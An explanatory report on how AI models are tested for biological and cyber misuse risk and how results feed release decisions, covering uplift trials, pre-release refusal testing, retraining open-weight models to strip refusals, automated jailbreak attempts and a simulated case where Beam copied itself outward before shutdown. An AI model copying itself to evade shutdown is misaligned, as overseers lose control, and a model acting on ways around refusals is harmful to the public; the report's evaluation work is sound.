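Unlike the tests described so far, a controlled trial includes people using the model. Testers might recruit 40 novices and randomly assign half to use both an AI model and the internet, while the other half use only the internet. The comparison group needs ordinary resources because otherwise testers would credit the model with help that a search engine could have given.

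Testers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they substitute a safer task, such as planning how to produce a harmless virus. Experts score every plan out of 20 with the same rubric, without knowing which plans were made with the model. If the group with the model averages 11 and the comparison group averages 8, the measured uplift is 3 points.

With so few people, some of that difference could be luck. If individual scores vary by about 5 points around their group's average (a standard deviation of 5), the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from −0.2 to 6.2, so the model might have made no difference or helped twice as much as measured. Four times as many participants would narrow the range to between 1.4 and 4.6.

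Small trials are even less informative when nobody succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all 10 participants fail is (1 − p)¹⁰, which drops to 5% only when p reaches about 26%. A developer who sees all 10 fail therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that about one novice in four would succeed.

| Participants, all of whom fail | Highest success rate still consistent with the result |
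|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Until recently, the few public studies of novices doing hands-on laboratory work with AI had at most 10 participants or were brief.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

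The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For the internet group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging so participants couldn't get outside help.

The tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

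Laboratory measurements against fixed criteria replaced expert marks. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers, and the staff who measured them didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered the trial's design before it began. After the trial ended, but before they learned who was in which group, they relaxed the criterion for virus production.

Hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks.

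| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI group did slightly worse, by a difference of one person. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

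The other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

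The models were less useful than expected from their benchmark scores. They often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices didn't know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody do it. Four in ten people in the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while the group without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

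This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but not of much more. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But the study may also understate the current risk, because the models are now more than a year old and the participants were beginners with AI as well as with biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design.

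Models from the same period helped novices far more when all the work was on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. The accuracy estimate is less reliable than it looks because only 10 people did all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it.

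The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. An uplift trial therefore measures people's skill with AI as well as the AI's ability, and that skill can improve after release even if the model stays the same. A developer that relies on a trial with inexperienced users should expect its estimate of uplift to become too low over time.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

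OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October, received revised versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes knowledge questions, agent tasks, probing by its own virologists and tests of refusals. The report does not include a controlled trial. The laboratory work alone in Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, more than twice the time between SecureBio's first access and the model's release.

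SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model. One kind had its biological filters turned off but kept its trained refusals. A "railfree" version, which OpenAI did not release, had neither the filters nor the refusals. Others had all the safeguards planned for the public release.

With the filters off, the model scored about 61% on the VCT, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did equally well on a newer edition that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts, so the score is less likely to come from test-taking tricks. The scores are corrected for refusals, so they measure what the model knew rather than what the public could get from it. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored about three points lower. The new model also did slightly better than Astra on a test about human pathogens but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biology. SecureBio concluded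 that the model was highly capable but not a distinct step up from its predecessors.

Results on the agent tasks were similar. The railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6% at rebuilding published biological tools, and a score above 100% means that its copy outperformed the published tool. On a hazardous task related to DNA order screening, it scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

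The most important finding came from the same hazardous task, when SecureBio looked at how often each version refused to do it.

| Version | Filters | Trained refusals | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, filters off | Off | On | 2.1% |
| Updated version, filters off | Off | On | 100% |
| Three versions with full safeguards | On | On | 100% |
| Railfree version | Off | Removed | 0% |

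The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused such requests, although previous OpenAI models had refused all of them even with their filters off. In some cases it replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and continued, but SecureBio notes that this help could still transfer to a harmful case. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

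SecureBio could see the fault because it could switch off one layer and observe the other. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen a 100% refusal rate throughout and missed it.

The fault mattered even though the filters were blocking these requests. If the filters miss 1 harmful request in 100 and the trained refusals stop only 2.1% of those, almost 1 in 100 still succeeds. If the trained refusals also missed only 1 in 100, and the two layers failed independently, 1 in 10,000 would succeed. The real improvement would be smaller, because a trick that gets past one layer may get past the other. But for trusted users whose filters are off, the trained refusals may be the only one of the two layers left.

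The perfect score after the repair may overstate how well the repair worked. OpenAI knew which kind of request the early version had failed on, so the updated version could have learned to refuse that kind and little else. Also, a model that refused all 100 requests in a benchmark could still fail on 3% of similar requests, and an attacker would look for requests unlike those in the benchmark. New requests in neighbouring categories would test the repair better than the original benchmark.

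Despite those doubts, this is a clear success for testing before release. SecureBio found the fault within four days, and OpenAI could replace the model version before anyone outside the company depended on it.

### A comparison with cyber security

Cyber testers have an easier job in one respect, because they can let a model carry out a complete attack on a simulated network without endangering anybody. AISI builds these networks, called cyber ranges. The tests need no stand-in for the dangerous task, and no novices, because the model works alone. Testers then check whether it compromised the network.

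AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far. Unlike earlier ranges, this one contained no weakness planted for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

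Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI ran the cyber test on a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. The results became public two weeks after the model's release.

Twelve successes in twelve runs leave less doubt than ten failures by ten novices, because the success rate is clearly high, at least 78% by the same calculation. The larger uncertainty is how closely the range resembles a real company. AISI switched the cyber safeguards off, and no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than the range required. That is a fair description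 of their skill, but the results don't establish a minimum for how well the models would do against a well-defended company.

A range can't show progress from one model to the next if every model completes it or every model fails it. Counting completed steps helps in the second case. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview finished an earlier 32-step range in only 3 of 10 attempts in April, but it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Hong and colleagues' 22 laboratory steps similarly revealed differences between the groups that the few full successes could not. For the next version of its hardest range, AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which would show how much the accidental head start had helped.

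## What changes when the model's weights will be public?

SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards only because OpenAI supplied an unreleased version. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill can make such a version, so the assessment has to cover what other people could turn the model into.

Users can train an open-weight model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. They can run it without the filters on the developer's servers. They can also connect it to a web browser or specialist software, which may make it more capable than when the developer tested it.

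For these reasons, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats testing maliciously retrained versions of a model as a necessary step before release. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It reports that a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals, and that users sometimes weaken them by accident when training on harmless data.

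Retraining the largest models takes expertise and a lot of computing power, so few attackers could do it. But one capable team can remove the refusals and publish the modified model for anyone to download. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that the refusals will stop an unskilled attacker. Tse and colleagues also recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, because the developer can't add protection later.

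### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight language models, the gpt-oss pair, in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing and another to do as well as possible on biology with the help of a web browser, and OpenAI released neither version.

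The version trained to stop refusing complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On written questions about the stages of a biological attack, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Other results were less worrying. The biology version did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's hosted model o3 by one point on one test and lost to it on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On most of the tests, at least one other open model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Extra training in cybersecurity made little difference. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might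 add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't advance them substantially, which helped OpenAI decide to release the model.

The comparisons weren't entirely fair. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models as it had gpt-oss, so comparing them probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The comparison with o3 may have made it look safer. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. But OpenAI could watch and block people who used o3, so a real attacker might have got much less help from it.

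Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Smaller developers could test those two changes even if they can't match OpenAI's training budget. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a determined attacker might do better than they did, for example by restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

### Reflection's assessment of Beam

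Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, has about 501 billion parameters and is built mainly for coding, reasoning and agent tasks. Reflection published the weights on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The safety results are in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, dated November 2026.

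Reflection assessed Beam in four risk categories: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence, and loss of control, which covers models that resist or evade their operators. For biology, it compared Beam with 12 other open models, using tests from SecureBio.

| Test | Beam | Expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 31% | 1st | 61% (Beam) |
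| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% | 8th | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8th | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The human-pathogen test has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. A score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists, who answered only questions suited to their expertise. Beam scored almost twice that, but all 13 models beat the expert median. The top five were within one question of each other, so Beam's first place is very weak evidence that it knows more than the next four.

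Beam did less well on agent tasks. On a hazardous task related to DNA order screening, it averaged 27.9% and came eleventh. When Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each item, Beam scored 51.6% and came fifth. The higher figure may be a better guide to the risk because someone with a downloaded model can try as often as they like, though they would still have to recognise which attempt was best.

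Reflection also tested the model's refusals. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests in the BioTIER benchmark, more than any of the other models except Muse Glimmer. The testing company Gray Swan used an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts to get Beam to help with each of 50 biological scenarios. The attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the scenarios.

Those are good results for an open model, but they describe Beam as people download it. Reflection reports no test of a version retrained for misuse. Refusals probably hid little of Beam's knowledge, since it refused only 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions and none of the screening tasks. The larger unknown is how much more capable Beam would become if someone trained it further in biology.

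### The trial against Kimi K3

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical education and had not studied beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model. They had five hours to write, but not carry out, a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus from the past, with only the assigned model to help them.

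Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, wrote the rubric with two external specialists. It had 14 pass-or-fail criteria, weighted by how much each mattered to the plan's success. The criteria made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the necessary stages. Nemesys and the specialists left out several key criteria so that an attacker couldn't use the rubric as a guide. A specialist then graded every plan.

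| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too small and too narrow to show this. Every participant used AI, so the trial couldn't measure uplift over ordinary resources. If one of ten participants scores above zero, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Beam's refusals may also have held its users back. If so, a version without them would have helped more. The trial is better read as weak evidence that Beam, as released, helps novices no more than Kimi K3 does.

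### What the "Limited" rating means

Reflection rated Beam "Limited" in all four categories. Under its Open Safety Framework, "Limited" means the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the threats people face, compared with similar open models. For biology, Reflection reasoned that Beam's capabilities were within the range of existing models and that the trial had shown no gain over Kimi K3. It also considered the practical obstacles to misuse that lie outside any model.

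The chemical and cyber ratings rest on similar comparisons. Beam scored 62.4% on a test of chemical knowledge, where the models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. In cyber security, it solved 9 of 14 easy challenges and roughly half of the medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. For loss of control, Reflection judged that people could still monitor, evaluate and control the model, even though in one simulated scenario Beam began copying itself to an outside workspace to finish a job before its shutdown. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

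Beam's "Limited" rating is compatible with a score twice as high as the expert reference, because people could already download other models that knew about as much, so it doesn't mean that Beam knows little about dangerous pathogens. The rating also depends on Reflection's untested assumption that Beam would gain no more from malicious retraining than those models would.

Meta used a similar comparison for Code World Model, a much smaller open-weight model that writes code. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model generally did no better in biology, chemistry and cyber security than three open models from 2025. It scored 31.2% on the human-pathogen test, compared with 48.1% for gpt-oss-120b, the best of the three. Meta rated the risk "moderate" and released the weights.

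Meta deliberately left malicious retraining out of its tests. It assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models, and planned to explore such tests in future. The assumption is weak because an attacker can download a model that someone else has retrained. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The omission probably mattered little for Code World Model, which trailed the other models in biology and rarely refused the test questions. It matters more for a model like Beam, which ranks near the top on some tests.

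### How small increases add up

There is a good argument for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects nobody. It also denies the model to scientists who want to study it and to hospitals that need to keep patient data on their own computers. The developer shouldn't be blamed for a danger that other companies have already created.

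Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack that relies on open models is 1%, and developers may release any model that raises that chance by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Adds 0.2 points or less? | Total within 1.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.2% | Yes | Yes |
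| Second | 1.2% | 1.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 1.4% | 1.6% | Yes | No |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 1.8% | Yes | No |
| Fifth | 1.8% | 2.0% | Yes | No |

Each release passes the marginal test, but after five of them the chance of an attack has doubled to 2%, a level no one decided was acceptable.

Test scores have already climbed in this way. The best of Meta's three comparison models scored 48.1% on the human-pathogen test, slightly below the worst of the 13 models in Reflection's comparison, which scored 48.3%. Reflection used a newer edition of the test, so the scores are only roughly comparable, and higher scores don't directly mean more attacks. Still, a developer can now release a far more capable model than Code World Model and correctly report that it is no more capable than competing models.

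The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It says companies or regulators should first decide how much total risk is tolerable, then compare marginal risk with that fixed level. In the example, a ceiling of 1.5% would have stopped the third release. Wallace and colleagues also want developers of open models to consider absolute risk, because a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level.

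A ceiling on total risk also has a weakness, because developers can't recall models that are already public. If those models have pushed the risk above the ceiling, blocking a new model that is exactly equivalent to one of them wouldn't bring the risk back down. A sensible rule would allow a true equivalent, but require any release that adds risk to keep the total under the ceiling.

It is hard to prove that a model adds nothing, though. Test scores are often uncertain by several points, so several small but real increases in a row could each look like zero. Developers can detect the total increase by comparing every new model with the same older model as well as with the latest rivals. Reflection's comparison included gpt-oss-120b, which could serve as that older model.

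The total risk can also fall, because better defences, such as stricter checks on DNA orders, reduce the risk from every model that is already public. They are one of the few ways to make up for a release that turns out to have been a mistake.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Some developers filter the training data to try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. This suits open weights better than refusals or output filters, which users can switch off. Users may still be able to add what was left out, as outside scientists did when they retrained Evo on viruses.

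*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in Evo 2, whose developers had also filtered its training data. The paper's framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a biological tool models viral sequences, predicts the effects of mutations, and predicts virulence, meaning how severe a disease a virus causes.

Evo 2's developers filtered its training data, but Wei and colleagues found that further training quickly restored the missing knowledge in some cases. When it improved the model's performance on viral sequences, the improvement extended beyond the viruses used in the training. Even before this training, Evo 2 contained some signals relevant to misuse, which the researchers could extract with a simple method. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on filtering alone. They tested only Evo 2, so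 filtering may work better or worse in other models.

The effects of data filtering seem to last longer in language models. Tse and colleagues summarise recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far better than models given safeguards after training. Filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Techniques for making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it instead of removing it.

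One possible reason for the difference is that much of the knowledge a language model needs for dangerous work is specific facts, which it can't easily work out from other text. A genome model learns general patterns, and viruses may share enough of these with other organisms that the model can learn about viruses indirectly. Neither set of studies tests this explanation directly.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is weak evidence against filtering. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biological datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model that had the full amount. The evidence is weak because halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

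Even if a gap in the model's knowledge survives retraining, it gives less protection when the model can search the web. Tse and colleagues warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies or that it finds with a search tool. Developers also don't yet know exactly which training material produces which capabilities, so they may filter out too little or remove useful science.

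Reflection filtered Beam's training data for personal information and sexual content, among other things, but describes no filter for hazardous biology. For future models, it plans to add filters for individual harms. Testers should try to restore the knowledge that such a filter removes, and give the model a search tool, before they count the filter as a safeguard.

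## How do the results become a decision to release, restrict or delay?

A test score or a red rating reduces risk only if someone acts on it, so many developers make if-then commitments. Under these commitments, if a system reaches a stated capability, a stated safeguard must be in place before release. For example, a developer might promise that if its model gives novices substantial help with dangerous laboratory work, it will offer the model only through a hosted service with a tested biology filter.

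A developer's commitment must specify both the risk that would trigger action and the action it would take. A promise to take "appropriate measures" if risk becomes "unacceptable" commits the developer to nothing, because the developer can decide later what those words mean.

### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

Public health officials use triggers agreed in advance to make decisions in emergencies. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls a night in 2023 after bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. They compared emergency-room data with earlier years, found nothing unusual and advised waiting. Without an agreed trigger, they could easily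 have raised a false alarm or dismissed a real threat.

Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI and biology. One is evidence that somebody without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required an expert. Another is an order to a DNA company for a dangerous sequence that an AI tool designed. Governments should watch for both, but these events would usually happen after a model's release. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs triggers that its own tests can detect beforehand.

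### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

One convincing demonstration may be enough to show that a system has a dangerous capability. Ruling out a capability is harder, because testers have to find no sign of it using tests that would very probably have revealed it if it existed.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. Its test detects the capability 70% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. If the test is positive, the chance rises to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.04) = 78%. If the test is negative, the chance falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.76) = 7%. If the test had a 95% detection rate and the same false alarm rate, a negative result would lower the chance to 1.3%.

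Whether 7% is low enough depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm, and effective safeguards would have drawbacks equivalent to 30 units. The safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 30 / 1,000 = 3%. The developer should therefore add them after a negative result from the weaker test, even though the model is probably harmless, but can leave them out after a negative result from the better test.

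The same evidence may not justify a more expensive response. If the only available safeguard were cancelling the release, at a cost of 100, the break-even point would be 10%, so the developer should release the model despite the 7% chance. Failing to rule out a danger is often a good reason to add a filter, but a much weaker reason to withhold a useful model.

The choice of rule also affects how well developers test. A developer that must add safeguards only when tests find a danger has a reason to test badly, because a weak test finds little. If it must add safeguards unless tests rule the danger out, a better test could save it money by showing that they aren't needed.

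### The companies' biological thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's model reports call CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model would help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs from top programmes |
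| Kind of weapon | Known | Novel, with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19 |
| Amount of help | Significant | Replaces a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
| Anthropic's plan | Filters, checks on trusted users, red-teaming and security against theft | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, plus advice to policymakers on the worst threats |

OpenAI's "High" level for biology is close to CB-1, since it concerns novices and known threats. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines its cyber threshold differently, as enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply this threshold, the company has to estimate both the model's abilities and the damage attackers would do.

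These thresholds bind the companies less than their if-then form suggests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

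Anthropic expects to meet its own industry standard at CB-1, although it won't guarantee this. Its plan contains no similar expectation for CB-2, where the danger is greatest and the standard requires safeguards that would stop even well-resourced attackers.

Companies can also change a threshold as their models approach it. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for which CB-2 was a close call. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording counts only models that can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways of helping to build a novel weapon. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the wording so that its models would pass, but outsiders could have dismissed that suspicion more easily if the company had tested the models against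 both wordings and published both results.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The existing framework had just led OpenAI to act before it was certain of a danger. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cites preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks as one reason for strengthening its safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level, so acting on preliminary evidence had given the company two extra weeks to prepare.

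### How far the thresholds differ

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. It cites a METR review that found capability thresholds in only 9 of 12 published safety policies.

The differences between companies are easiest to see in cyber security. OpenAI has two levels based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind has one based on expected harm. Anthropic deferred setting a cyber threshold in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026, though it still runs cyber tests. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, and no test result would trigger a cyber commitment at Anthropic. Companies also often use private tests, so outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed any of these thresholds.

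Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, based on expected harm, which each company could make stricter. For each kind of attack, the expected yearly harm is:

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 200 units a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 1.5%, it adds 100 units, for a total of 300. This assumes a hosted service open to anyone. For other forms of release, the assessor multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor, which is below 1 for restricted access and may be above 1 for open weights. If those factors were 0.2 and 3, the same model would add 20 units under restricted access and 300 with open weights. A company could therefore stay within the common threshold with one form of release and exceed it with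 another.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could start from an estimate of global losses, about $500 billion a year, although they had to assume many of the other values. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any number. The formula still shows which facts are missing, but companies can't yet replace their differently worded biological thresholds with a shared figure.

### Fable 5 and its biology filters

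When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately kept the model from answering almost all biology questions. A filter detected these questions and sent them to an older, less capable model. Users could ask Fable 5 about law or accounting, but a question about flu symptoms might go to the older model.

Anthropic judged that the underlying model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its model report, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a secondary summary of that report, describes a planning exercise in which teams of general biologists using the model did about 72 working days' work in 16 hours and outperformed teams of specialists. Planning is only part of making a weapon, but CB-2 concerns scarce expertise, so this result made it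 harder to rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

The wide filter looks like a precaution. Anthropic did not believe that the model had crossed CB-2, but still applied the filter to a broader range of uses, much as it plans to do above that threshold under its policy. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The wide filter mostly affected biologists and patients, because their harmless questions looked too much like dangerous ones.

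In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, retrained it and cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. The new filter still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their research. Anthropic says it checked that the filter still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses.

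Anthropic made a similar decision for its next models. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach CB-2 but finds limited evidence for ruling it out. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test of biological design, the reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so a model that fell short might succeed with more. The evidence is sufficient for a company that keeps its safeguards on anyway, but it wouldn't justify removing them.

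A safeguard also has to be active wherever the commitment to use it applies. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that its biological filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The danger was limited because contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but the company still did not follow its own rule.

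### If-then rules for biological tools

Most groups that build biological tools have no safety framework, so RAND has proposed one that governments and institutions could apply to the whole field. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026) links specific hazardous capabilities to thresholds, and the thresholds to policy responses. Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools, and that current rules can't respond to a new hazard in near real time. People at an earlier workshop strongly supported rules of this kind, as RAND reports in *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*.

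The "then" in RAND's framework can be a public policy, whereas in a company's framework it is usually something the company does to its own model. For instance, if one kind of tool became able to replace months of specialist laboratory work, funders might require hosted access for later tools of that kind, and DNA companies might update their screening. Better screening would also reduce the risk from open-weight tools people have already downloaded.

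Governments need time to prepare such responses, and Berke and colleagues include actions to take before a capability arrives. The 2025 National Academies report suggested watching for an even earlier sign, the collection of a dataset that could teach a model a hazardous skill. Officials should then start looking for models with that skill. This warning could come before anyone has published a model's weights. It would also produce more false alarms, because nobody may ever use the data that way. It should therefore lead to closer monitoring rather than restrictions.

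### Matching access to risk

An individual developer can use NTI's managed-access framework, in which Carter and Butchello describe four risk levels. Ideally, biosecurity experts would set a tool's level after a full assessment. Where that isn't possible, the developer compares the tool with a list of ways people could misuse tools of its type and judges how much it would help with any of them. The developer also considers a higher level if the tool has extra risk factors, such as new experimental data.

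| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers many kinds of protein or genome, without laboratory confirmation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
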